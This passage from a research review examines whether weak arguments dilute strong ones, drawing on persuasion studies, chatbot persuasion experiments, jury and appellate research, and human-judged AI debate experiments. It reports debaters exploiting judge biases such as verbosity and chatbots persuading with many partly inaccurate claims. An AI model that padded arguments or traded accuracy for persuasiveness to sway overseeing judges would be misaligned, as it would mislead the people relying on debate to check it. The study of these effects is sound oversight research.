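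Nine arguments usually take more words than three, so Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students might have gone by length rather than by the number of arguments. In training, a judge who counts arguments rewards a debater for finding separate ones, while a judge who goes by length also rewards it for padding a single argument. The judge model at Google DeepMind preferred long critiques, which is a bias toward length rather than number.

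### Expertise and bias

The students in Wood and colleagues' study also rated the speaker as more expert when his arguments were longer. Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Tormala thought that a speaker with many arguments would seem more expert but also more biased, and they tested this in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 369 people saw an Instagram story that recommended a brand of cold-brew coffee with either three or nine arguments, drawn at random from a list of ten. Nine arguments made the person who posted it seem more expert and more biased. People rated the coffee slightly higher after nine arguments, but were no more interested in trying it.

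In the second experiment, 374 participants read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem more expert and more biased, but did not change people's opinion of the restaurant, their interest in trying it or their wish to hear from the reviewer again.

In the third, 969 people read between one and ten of these reviews. They saw the reviewer as both more expert and more biased once there was a second review, and their opinions of the restaurant were no better after ten reviews than after one. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, and on average they thought 3.3 would be too many.

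Catapano concludes that the effects of perceived expertise and perceived bias cancel out. People who thought the reviewer was more expert liked the restaurant more, and people who thought the reviewer was more biased liked it less. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers assigned the number of arguments at random but could not assign how expert or biased the reviewer seemed. Something similar may have happened with Pulapura and colleagues' text messages, where needless reasons neither helped nor measurably harmed the speaker.

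Adding, counting and averaging with a starting impression would all produce a higher verdict from ten good reviews than from one, so they fit a flat line between the two poorly. With a starting impression, for example, one argument of strength 8 gives the undecided judge a verdict of 4.0, and ten give 7.3. Plain averaging fits well, because ten equally good reviews have the same mean as one. Bayes' rule also fits well, because ten reviews of one restaurant by one person overlap heavily, and a sensible reader may treat them as a single report that the reviewer liked it. The coffee arguments overlapped less, and having more of them helped slightly.

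*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (Bergman, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, attributes the harm from giving many arguments to perceived persuasive intent instead of bias. Many arguments can clearly help when the audience cares more about expertise, and clearly hurt when it cares more that the source isn't trying to persuade. In AI debate, where both sides openly argue to win, a long list might still make a debater look knowledgeable, so a debater could gain more from additional arguments than a restaurant reviewer does.

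*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade people less after disclosing that they intend to persuade. In a debate, however, this effect would apply to both sides, and it wouldn't by itself cause an additional argument to make a side's case less persuasive.

### Factual claims in political conversations

By far the largest experiments on the number of arguments involve chatbots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and the positions covered 707 issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine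 minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers had GPT-4o list the fact-checkable claims in each chatbot message. It found 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's.

Each chatbot followed one of eight strategies, assigned at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting plenty of facts and evidence. The fact-based strategy worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

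Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the number of claims could explain 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, which differed in model, training method and strategy. The figure was 75% when they included only models with their developers' own training. Random assignment shows that the strategies caused differences in persuasion, but not that the number of claims did, because a chatbot told to use evidence may also give better arguments.

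The claims were less accurate when there were more of them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. Without those instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. It still made about twice as many accurate claims with the instructions, roughly 15 per conversation compared with fewer than 8.

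The persuasion does not seem to have come from falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

One of Hackenburg and colleagues' training methods resembles what a debater would go through. They trained a model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. With open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation, although nobody had told the system to favour claims, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. At 0.30 points each, the additional claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points,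 so most of the gain must have come from something else, which could include stronger arguments.

Newer models may produce more claims without any such selection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the same persuasion instructions as the earlier experiments on 60 of the same issues, and found 2.01 claims per message, up from 0.70. A newer model is the most obvious reason for the increase, but the comparison wasn't controlled.

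### Limiting a chatbot to human speed

In further experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared chatbots with human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants talked by text to a person or an AI without knowing which. The AI persuaded them more than any group of humans did.

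The AI replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI whose replies were about as short and as slow as the debaters'. They also gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters then made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6.

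| Persuader | Claims per conversation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 37 | 13.9 |

Across 13 conditions, the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words into the same model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, as the share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the other party had lied.

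However, the number of claims can't explain every result in the table. The slow AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters persuaded people in other ways. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, questions or the other person's values than on facts in 71% of their conversations.

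Simply adding up the effects of claims does not fit the two AI rows well. If 12 equally strong claims move opinions by 9.7 points, 37 should move them by about 30, but the unlimited AI moved them by only 13.9. Adding could still explain the results if later claims overlap with earlier ones, or if conversation itself persuades people. For example, a base of 7.7 points plus 0.17 points per claim comes within 1.3 points of every row. But that base can't apply to every persuader, because the ordinary people in the study moved opinions by only 4.7 points, less than the base alone.

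Averaging can also match the two AI rows if the starting impression weighs as much as about ten claims. With that weight, it gives the coached debaters only 5.7 points instead of 9.7, unless their claims were stronger than the AI's. Almost any rule will fit four numbers if the strength of the claims or the base can vary between persuaders.

### Number without strength

These results fit counting or adding arguments better than averaging them. A judge who takes a plain average of the claims' strength is no more convinced by 25 more claims of the same quality, and is less convinced if the later ones are worse. GPT-4o's claims became less accurate as they became more numerous, yet the fact-based strategy was still the most persuasive. This would be strong evidence against averaging if people had noticed the false claims and thought less of them. But people mostly couldn't tell which claims were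 false, so the average claim may have seemed as strong as before.

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations for why the number of claims predicts persuasion, and say that their data can't distinguish between them:

- Each additional claim may contribute a little, as an adding judge would have it.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person best. Someone who goes by the maximum would then be easier to persuade with more claims.
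- People may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which is counting.

The idea that people judge a list by its strongest claim is less plausible for the longest lists. If the strengths of claims were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the strongest of three would average 7.5 and the strongest of nine 9.0. Going from 12 claims to 37 would raise the strongest claim's average only from 9.2 to 9.7. For this to explain the unlimited AI's lead, a few claims would have to be far stronger than the rest, at least for the person reading them. That is possible if different people find different arguments decisive.

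Two other results bear on whether people count arguments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). This fits Wood and colleagues' results if people who know less rely more on volume. But Petty and Cacioppo's theory implies that opinions based on cues fade faster than those based on careful thought, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, though the humans' remaining effect was too small to measure well.

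A single argument can also contain several factual claims. Someone who argues that a tax would hurt small firms might support this one argument with six figures. A conversation with 37 claims could therefore contain six arguments, the same number as a conversation with 12 claims, but with more support for them. Any rule that takes account of strength would then favour the longer conversation. Participants rated the AI's arguments about 12 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, when it had to write briefly and slowly. But they gave one rating for the whole conversation, so nobody knows whether the additional claims were weak arguments, strong arguments or supporting detail.

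To tell the rules apart, researchers would need ratings of how far each claim moves people when they read it alone, and would need to vary strength and number separately. Suppose a chatbot makes 12 strong claims to one group, and the same 12 plus 25 weak but favourable ones to another. If people average the strength of the claims, the second group should usually be less convinced. If they go by the strongest claim, both groups should be equally convinced. If they add up the strengths, the second group should be modestly more convinced, and if they count the claims, it should be as convinced as if the extra 25 were strong. The experiment would also need an opponent, as mock trials have, because when a chatbot talks to someone alone, no one else is there to attack its weak claims.

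## Studies of mock jurors and courts

A trial is the closest human equivalent to AI debate. Two sides argue for opposite answers, each can attack the other's arguments, and someone who didn't see the events picks a winner. Most of the research uses mock jurors, who read or watch an invented case and say how they would decide it.

In a trial, unlike a debate, a prosecutor must prove every element of a crime, for example that the defendant took the car, that it belonged to someone else and that he meant to keep it. So a jury that acquits because the argument about intent is weak is reasoning correctly, however good the evidence that he took the car. If a jury thinks each of three independent elements is 90% likely, the whole charge is only 73% likely. The defence needs to defeat only one element. Geiger (2004), in *Persuasive Strategies and Closing Arguments in a Trial Setting*, cites the law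 professor Steven Lubet's advice to build a closing argument around a single element when that is enough to win. A weak argument can therefore count as diluting a strong one only when both support the same element.

### One, four or seven arguments

Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974) gave each side in a simulated trial one, four or seven arguments. Later writers interpret the result differently. *The Science of Advocacy*, a guide for trial lawyers by Penrod, Linz and colleagues based on psychological research, cites the experiment as evidence that a lawyer who has made one or two arguments gains by adding three to five more, but that further arguments have a negligible effect. It recommends about seven in a closing argument. Geiger cites the same experiment, along with one by Eagly, as showing that too many arguments confuse and disorient jurors.

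The experiment can't support either claim about long lists, because no side had more than seven arguments. An eighth might help, do nothing or cause confusion. The figure of seven in the advice to lawyers may just be the largest number that Calder and colleagues tried. The claim about confusion may come from Eagly's 1974 paper on persuasion, which was about how comprehensible arguments are rather than their number.

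Even if persuasion does rise quickly at first and then level off, jurors could be either averaging arguments or adding them. If they average arguments of strength 8 with a starting impression of 0, their verdicts are 4.0 after one argument, 6.4 after four and 7.0 after seven. Verdicts also level off under adding if jurors answer on a scale with a ceiling. If each argument doubles the odds of guilt, a juror who starts at even odds reaches a probability of 67% after one argument, 94% after four and 99% after seven.

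Trials with two opposing sides allow a better test of how jurors combine arguments. A side leads by three arguments whether the count is four against one or seven against four. If all the arguments are equally strong, a juror who adds them up should favour the leading side by the same amount in both cases. A juror who averages both sides' arguments into one running verdict should favour it twice as much at four against one (a verdict of 4.0) as at seven against four (2.0), because each argument counts for less in a longer trial. A juror who judges each side only by its strongest argument should call both cases a tie.

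### Irrelevant facts about a defendant

Smith, Stasson and Hawkes (1998) tested whether irrelevant information dilutes evidence of guilt. In their first study, people judged a criminal case that included positive, negative or neutral information about the defendant's character. The character information changed how they felt about the defendant but did not dilute their judgements of guilt.

The case contained more relevant evidence than earlier dilution experiments, which often gave people only one or two relevant facts, such as how many hours a student studied. Smith and colleagues therefore varied the amount of relevant evidence in a second study and found dilution only when there was little relevant evidence.

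Averaging can explain part of this. Suppose a juror starts undecided, at 0, and averages that starting point equally with the value of each piece of evidence. After one piece with a value of 8, a neutral fact with a value of 0 lowers the verdict from 4.0 to 2.67, a loss of a third. After eight such pieces, the same fact lowers the verdict from 7.1 to 6.4, a loss of a tenth. Averaging therefore implies that dilution shrinks but persists as the evidence grows, and an experiment would need many more participants to detect the smaller loss.

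The researchers also gave people no midpoint on the rating scale. Tetlock and Boettger's participants knew that the average student had a grade of 3.0, which gave them an obvious default when the information seemed useless. A juror has no such average. Since dilution still appeared in the second study, a marked midpoint can't be necessary for it.

If these results carry over to AI debate, filler should harm a case most in short exchanges, where a debater has room for only one or two relevant points. The results are less informative about weak arguments. Jurors may be able to set a defendant's character aside because it clearly belongs to a different question, whether they like him. A weak argument about whether he was at the scene bears on the same question as the strong one, so it may be harder to set aside.

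### When a weak case helps the other side

McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, studied whole cases instead of single arguments. In four experiments, they recorded how people's confidence changed as they heard one side of a dispute and then the other. Separate judgements showed that some of the cases weakly supported their own side. Hearing one of these weak cases second often made people more confident that the first side was right. This was more likely when the first case was stronger.

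None of the four combining rules leads to that result. Suppose the prosecution's case has a strength of 8 and the defence's has a strength of 2 in the other direction. For a juror who adds, the defence's case lowers the verdict from 8 to 6. For a juror who keeps a running average with a starting impression of 0, it lowers the verdict from 4.0 to 2.0. A juror who counts arguments, or who compares the best argument on each side, also has more reason to favour the defence after hearing its case.

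Averaging also predicts the wrong direction for the effect of the prosecution's strength. In a running average, an item moves the verdict in proportion to its distance from the current verdict. A weak defence is further from a strong prosecution case than from a weak one, so it should help the defendant most when the prosecution has been most convincing. McKenzie and colleagues found that a weak defence was most likely to backfire after a strong prosecution case.

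Their explanation is that people compare a case with a reference point, a standard that the case has to exceed before it helps the side presenting it. McKenzie and the two co-authors call this standard demanding because people expect each side to give a biased summary of the evidence, and a side that has picked its best material ought to look good. They also call it malleable because circumstances can raise or lower it. A strong opening case seems to raise it.

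A simple example with made-up numbers shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose a case moves a juror's confidence towards its own side by its strength minus the reference point, and the reference point is 3 plus half the strength of the case that came first. The table shows how far a second case with a strength of 5 moves the juror towards its own side.

| Rule | After a first case of strength 2 | After a first case of strength 8 |
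|---|---|---|
| Adding | 5 | 5 |
| Averaging (running verdict) | 2 | 3 |
| Reference point | 1 | −2 |

The reference point is 4 after the weak opening and 7 after the strong one, so the same case helps in the first column and backfires in the second.

Another result supports the idea that suspicion of advocates sets the standard. A weak case moved confidence in the intended direction when it was clear that the case was unbiased. A juror who assumes that a lawyer would have used better evidence if there were any is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. The juror may also discount the prosecution's case until the defence has answered it, and stop doing so if the defence is weak.

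The model applies to whole cases and doesn't specify how people judge a case's strength from its arguments. They could average the arguments, add them or go by the best one, and then compare the result with the reference point. If they average, dilution within a side could do more harm than it would without that comparison. Counting the starting impression, Side A's strong argument alone averages 4.0, and its full set of four arguments averages 2.8. If the reference point is 3.5, adding the weak arguments turns a case that helps A into one that helps B.

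AI debate meets the conditions for this effect, because the judge knows that both debaters are advocates. It would most hurt a debater who follows a strong opening. But in these experiments the whole second case was weak. A debater who answers a strong opening with one strong argument and three weak ones may easily meet the standard if the judge remembers the strong one.

### The advice to drop weak issues

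In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the US Supreme Court decided that a lawyer appointed for a poor defendant need not raise every arguable issue the client wants raised. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that experienced advocates had always stressed dropping weaker arguments and focusing on one central issue, or a few at most. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that multiplying claims of error would dilute a good case without saving a bad one. Jackson also thought that a long list suggests the lawyer has little confidence in any item on it. On that account, judges draw a conclusion about the lawyer rather than average the strength of the arguments.

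In *Commonwealth v. Ellis* (1993), a Pennsylvania court said that the more claims an appeal contains, the less merit they usually have, and that a long list creates a presumption against every item on it. Epstein, in *The "Dilution" Effect and Sharper Advocacy*, traces this view to a 1982 article by Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appellate judge. Aldisert wrote, after about 15 years on the bench, that even when his court reversed a decision, the brief rarely showed more than one or two reversible errors. Epstein notes that this was one judge's experience and not necessarily scientific.

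The court also inferred more from Aldisert's observation than it supports. If no appeal contains more than two good issues, at least eight in a list of ten must be bad, but the bad ones don't necessarily make the good ones weaker. An appellant often needs only one serious error to win, so a correct decision should depend on the strongest issue. Suppose each issue has an independent 10% chance of being such an error. A brief with three issues then has a 27% chance of containing at least one, and a brief with ten has a 65% chance. The longer brief is better for the client unless the judges read it less carefully or trust it less.

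According to Epstein, lawyers who defend people sentenced to death ignore the advice and raise a great many claims. They can't tell which issue will catch a court's attention, and they hope that many small errors together will make the judges uncomfortable with the verdict. The first reason makes sense if judges go by the strongest issue alone but disagree about which one that is. The second makes sense only if judges add up the weight of the errors.

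The issues in an appeal may concern different rulings in the trial, so an appeal with ten issues is not quite an argument set. Epstein separates the number of claims from the number of reasons for a single claim, and the number of reasons is closer to the question about dilution. On that number, Epstein quotes an article for defence lawyers that says people average arguments worth 75 and 25 to get 50. If the average also includes a starting impression of 0, adding the weaker argument lowers the result much less, from 37.5 to 33.3. Epstein accepts that people average and cites Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiments on drug side effects as evidence, but those experiments did not test judges or legal arguments. Epstein's practical advice is milder than the theory, since it allows a lawyer to give two grounds when both are compelling, and often a fallback.

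Lawyers' long experience supports these rules less than one might expect. Penrod and colleagues point out that trial lawyers learn quickly when they break a rule of procedure, because the judge or the other side tells them, but get very little feedback on strategy. They don't find out whether a different approach would have won, and they tend to keep using what they think works. A lawyer who always drops weak issues never sees how the same case would have gone with those issues left in. A debater in training can try short and long lists of arguments on the same question thousands of times, so it could learn what judges respond to far more reliably than lawyers have.

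### What the records of appeals show

Records of real appeals don't support the advice either. *Does appellate folk wisdom hold up?* (2018) describes a study in which Steven Morrison and a colleague tested the belief that a good brief is short, cites few sources and raises no more than three issues, each stated in fewer than 75 words. The number of issues, the words per issue and the overall length of the brief had no statistically significant relation to the court's holding, the strength of its opinion or a ranking of outcomes. Citing more sources was associated with better holdings up to about 50 sources, and with better outcomes up to 43, after which the odds got worse.

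Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, studied civil appeals in three federal courts and found no evidence that short briefs are more persuasive. They found what they call provocative evidence in favour of long briefs from appellants, the side challenging the earlier decision. A brief's length is only a rough guide to how many arguments it makes, since a long brief may develop a single issue.

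Morrison concluded that lawyers should feel free to argue as few or as many issues as they like. The data can't justify that, because lawyers don't choose the number of issues at random. A lawyer may raise only one issue after finding a glaring error, but raise everything when no error stands out. Weak cases would then include more issues, and cases with more issues would lose more often even if every added issue helped.

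In an invented example of 200 appeals, half are strong cases and half are weak. In both groups, raising eight issues instead of two increases the chance of winning by five percentage points.

| Kind of case | Two issues | Eight issues |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 32 of 80 win (40%) | 9 of 20 win (45%) |
| Weak | 1 of 20 wins (5%) | 8 of 80 win (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 win (33%) | 17 of 100 win (17%) |

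A judge who saw only the bottom row would conclude that long lists of issues halve the chance of success. Aldisert and the Pennsylvania court may have reached their view this way. Even if they are right that long lists usually come from bad cases, they could be wrong that a lawyer with a good case should cut the list.

Other differences between cases push the figures the opposite way. A long, complicated trial gives the judge more chances to make a mistake and the lawyer more to write about, so appeals with long briefs may win more often for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Wealthy clients can also pay for better lawyers and longer briefs. Morrison's null result could mean that extra issues make no difference, or that they help or hurt but differences between cases hide the effect. To find out, researchers would have to give judges the same appeal with and without the weak issues.

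### What mock trials leave out

Most of the experiments that Penrod and colleagues draw on used college students in laboratories, and many of the tasks had nothing to do with juries. Researchers also try to hold the strength of the evidence constant to measure other influences. Penrod and colleagues stress that in real trials evidence matters far more than all those influences combined, and that tactics make the most difference in close cases. Such cases may be fairly rare. In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of 225 juries, only ten split six to six. If most juries are far from an even split, dilution that moves a juror slightly would seldom change a verdict.

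Real trials have some features that questionnaires lack. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real or mock juries that deliberated. The factors that consistently affected the decision included how the court defines key legal terms, which verdicts or sentences the jury can choose from, and how the trial is structured. Anyone designing an AI debate has to make similar choices, such as exactly which question the judge answers and in what order the debaters speak.

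During deliberation, jurors also hear a second round of arguments, from one another. If a jury of twelve is split eight to four, the majority will usually offer more arguments. For example, if each juror gives two different reasons, the majority gives sixteen and the minority eight. A juror who then joins the majority may have been persuaded by the arguments or by the number of people who held that view, and researchers can't tell which from the verdict alone.

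A juror who seems to count arguments may really be counting the people on each side, which matters for any rule describing how people combine arguments. Garold Stasser and three colleagues took up this problem in a 1984 study subtitled "Number of Supporters Versus Number of Supporting Arguments", published in a journal of the University of Alabama School of Law. Larger factions usually have more arguments, so an experimenter has to break that link to separate the two effects, for instance by giving the smaller faction the longer list. Repetition makes this harder, because five jurors who mention the same fingerprint have given only one argument between them.

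Faction size doesn't fully determine the outcome, either. In *Majority and minority influence*, Hutson-Comeaux had six-person mock juries, initially split four to two, deliberate on a civil lawsuit. Coders sorted the jurors' statements into informational influence, which works through facts and arguments, and normative influence, which works through the wish to fit in. Both the final verdicts and the jurors' own attitudes moved towards the faction that thought the defendant was not liable. This may be because the person suing has the burden of proof, which makes "not liable" easier to defend.

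Deliberation could either reduce dilution or increase it. One juror might keep reminding the others of the strongest piece of evidence, much as red type drew attention to serious side effects. But jurors also have to justify their views to each other, and in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, people who expected to justify their judgments showed more dilution. A single judge of an AI debate has no fellow jurors to give reminders or expect justifications, and several judges who vote without talking can't be following the others.

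Research on real juries gives some support to counting, though it concerns kinds of evidence rather than arguments. *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence* (2023), a discussion for teachers of trial advocacy, summarises a study of criminal trials in which juries were more likely to convict when the prosecution presented more kinds of evidence, regardless of how strong that evidence seemed. Juries that averaged strength should have been less persuaded by evidence that was varied but weak.

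The juries may still have been reasoning well, because different kinds of evidence tend to be more independent than several items of the same kind. Two eyewitnesses who stood together in bad light can make the same mistake, but an eyewitness and a bank record probably can't. The result is open to the same doubt as the records of appeals, because the police may find more kinds of evidence against guilty people.

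The same study tested the liberation hypothesis, the idea that jurors feel free to follow their sympathies when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. In ambiguous cases, where the prosecution's evidence was of moderate strength, several factors other than the evidence correlated strongly with the outcome. A few weak arguments could also most easily change the verdict in close cases, so any effect they have there would be hard to separate from other influences on the jury.

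## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

### A second reason in detective debates

In the experiment closest to the question, Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate between two language models about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and readers had to decide which model was right without seeing the story. A correct verdict earned them 50 cents on top of their fee.

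The models wrote 68 debates about four stories. Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used a technique meant to exploit a known bias. Three of the techniques mostly changed how the side argued, by having it keep returning to one opening fact, commit a logical fallacy, or describe ordinary facts in technical jargon. The fourth, which Liu and colleagues call verbosity, lengthened the side's speeches by adding more reasons.

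In a plain debate, each side laid out the facts that suited it, then gave one reason to suspect the person it accused and one reason to think the opponent's suspect was innocent. With the verbosity treatment, a side gave two reasons of each kind. Readers had only two suspects to choose from, so all four reasons supported the same answer.

Across all four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimate for verbosity was the largest, at 11.1 points, but only 72 people read those debates. Its interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, and the p-value rises from 0.052 to 0.209 after a correction for testing four techniques. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the longer argument sets won more verdicts, but it does make it very unlikely that they lost many.

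How far this counts against dilution depends on how strong the added reasons were. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 find the strongest reason for and against each suspect, and then a second reason that relied on different facts. The added reasons were meant to be second-best but not necessarily weak, and nobody rated their strength. In a story about a stolen necklace, the main reason to suspect Colonel Barrow was that he had gone to a restroom from which he could see the necklace. The added reason was that his baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide it. That was probably the strongest reason for one reader, who found the pockets more convincing than the other side's evidence about dents in the carpet and sided against the colonel, who was innocent.

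Adding a second reason slightly weaker than the first lowers the verdict of a judge who simply averages the strengths of the reasons, but raises the verdict of a judge who also averages in an undecided starting impression. A real gain from verbosity would therefore be evidence against simple averaging, but consistent with averaging that includes a starting impression. A test for dilution would have to add reasons whose strength is well below the judge's current verdict.

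### Length, selection and a silent opponent

Each added reason also made a speech about two sentences longer, so readers may have responded to length rather than to the number of reasons. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, longer arguments with the same content were more persuasive to students who could recall little about the topic. Liu and colleagues' readers knew nothing about the crime except what the debaters told them. If the extra length made speeches more persuasive, it could have offset the harm from weak reasons and hidden any dilution.

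The other three techniques added no reasons but still moved verdicts by 7.1, 7.2 and 9.2 points, compared with 11.1 for verbosity. The added reasons may therefore account for only about two to four points of verbosity's effect, and possibly for none, since a test found no significant difference between the four techniques (p = 0.96). An experiment would need nearly 5,000 readers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an 11-point shift from a 7-point one.

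Liu and colleagues also selected which debates people saw. They showed every altered debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated the debate again. People therefore never saw any debate in which extra reasons weakened a case enough to make a model switch away from it. This filter was sensible for testing whether bias can sway people at all, but it removed some of the cases in which dilution would show up.

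The opponent also had no chance to reply to the added reasons, because when Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches, they left the other side's as they were in the plain debate. In a live debate, the colonel's defender would have answered the point about the pockets, perhaps by asking how he got into the bedroom unnoticed.

The pooled result of 8.6 points also conceals a lopsided pattern:

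| Debate | Readers | Chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker altered | 149 | 49.7% |

Altering the second speaker's case gained that side 21 points over the plain debates, while altering the first speaker's case made no difference. A pattern this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 25. One would expect it from a judge who keeps a running average, because a new argument then helps the side that is behind more than the side that is ahead. However, the table covers all four techniques, only one of which added arguments. The plain row is also based on just four debates, so its 70.8% may not hold for debates in general.

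The advantage of speaking first is also hard to interpret, because the speaking order never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. In the plain debates, 75% of readers were right when the accuser spoke first, and 32% when the accuser spoke second, whereas Lopes's students leaned towards whatever came last. Among readers who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% in the second, and the first pair may have been easier.

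Of the 72 people who read a verbosity debate, 15 later identified both the altered side and the technique, more than for any other technique. Across all the altered debates, people who correctly named the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Perhaps they discounted its case once they noticed it had been altered. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

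The readers' written explanations suggest, though only weakly, that a single piece of evidence often decided their choice. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 readers who relied mainly on physical evidence, such as heel marks in the carpet, picked the right side, while only 4 of the other 16 did. In another story, about a missing quarterback, readers who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. People may also mention just one reason because it is quick to write down, however they combined the evidence.

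Liu and colleagues released their debates, verdicts and code. The debates suit a test of combining rules better than any of the other transcripts because the reasons are short, separate and already labelled, so new readers could judge each one alone. The existing verdicts are too few for this test, with about four or five readers for each verbosity debate. It would be more useful to reuse the stories in a new experiment with three versions of each case: a plain one, one with an extra reason, and one padded to the same length without a new reason. A fourth version with a deliberately weak reason would test dilution directly.

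### Debates in hundred-word turns

Carro and colleagues studied whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over statements about science and technology that few people know much about, such as one about whether anyone has built a working quantum computer. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and the two wrote their turns at the same time. The researchers showed each debate in both orders, so the effect of order could be separated from the effect of the story, unlike in Liu and colleagues' design.

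Five experiments had 507 participants in total. In the main one, 92 people said which of two statements they believed, read a debate about them and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), or from 38 correct answers to 53. After the debate, 19 people switched to the correct answer and four switched to the wrong one. In a comparison group of 80, a single AI consultant argued for one answer and took questions. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

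The improvement is encouraging, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. If all 92 people had guessed after the debate, a result at least as far from half as 53 correct answers would have occurred about 18% of the time. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size. There is better evidence that debate moved people toward the correct answers than that they were reliable afterward.

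Carro and colleagues then formed 72 groups of three readers who had read the same debate and took a majority vote in each group. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the reader's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, 58.6% of individual readers were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges who were each right that often would be correct 62.8% of the time, which is very close to the observed 62.5%. Voting therefore seems to have helped by cancelling out individual errors, and the gain from it isn't evidence of how each reader combined the arguments.

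The word limit left little room for separate weak and strong arguments, which makes it hard to find out whether one dilutes the other. In one debate, the two sides disagreed about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. The first speaker said in its opening turn that Concorde entered service in 1976, that an American ban dated from 1973 and that the ban kept Concorde off profitable routes. These are steps in one argument rather than three separate arguments. The argument has a gap, since the ban came three years before the service it supposedly restricted. A reader who marked the whole turn down for that gap would be judging one argument by its weakest step, which isn't dilution. Carro and colleagues also required every debater to stick to one coherent line of reasoning, which left even less room for a mix of weak and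 strong arguments.

Equal limits create a mathematical problem as well. If both sides give $n$ arguments, then for each side

$$\text{total strength} = n \times \text{mean strength},$$

so the side with the higher mean also has the higher total. Adding and averaging then always pick the same winner, and no number of verdicts could separate them. With two arguments each, for example, a side with strengths of 8 and 2 beats a side with 5 and 4 by 10 to 9 on the total and by 5 to 4.5 on the mean. In Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot conversations, by contrast, the number of claims ranged from about 3 to 37.

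Carro and colleagues released their data and code, which cover 200 debates. A reanalysis could test whether judges add or average argument strengths, but only using debates where one side happened to fit in more arguments than the other. It could more easily test whether judges go by the strongest argument alone, because the side with the strongest argument can have the lower mean. For example, a side with arguments rated 8 and 2 has the strongest argument, but a lower total and mean than a side with two arguments rated 6. Whether enough debates are like this depends on how often a 300-word case contains more than one real argument.

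### Judges who ask questions

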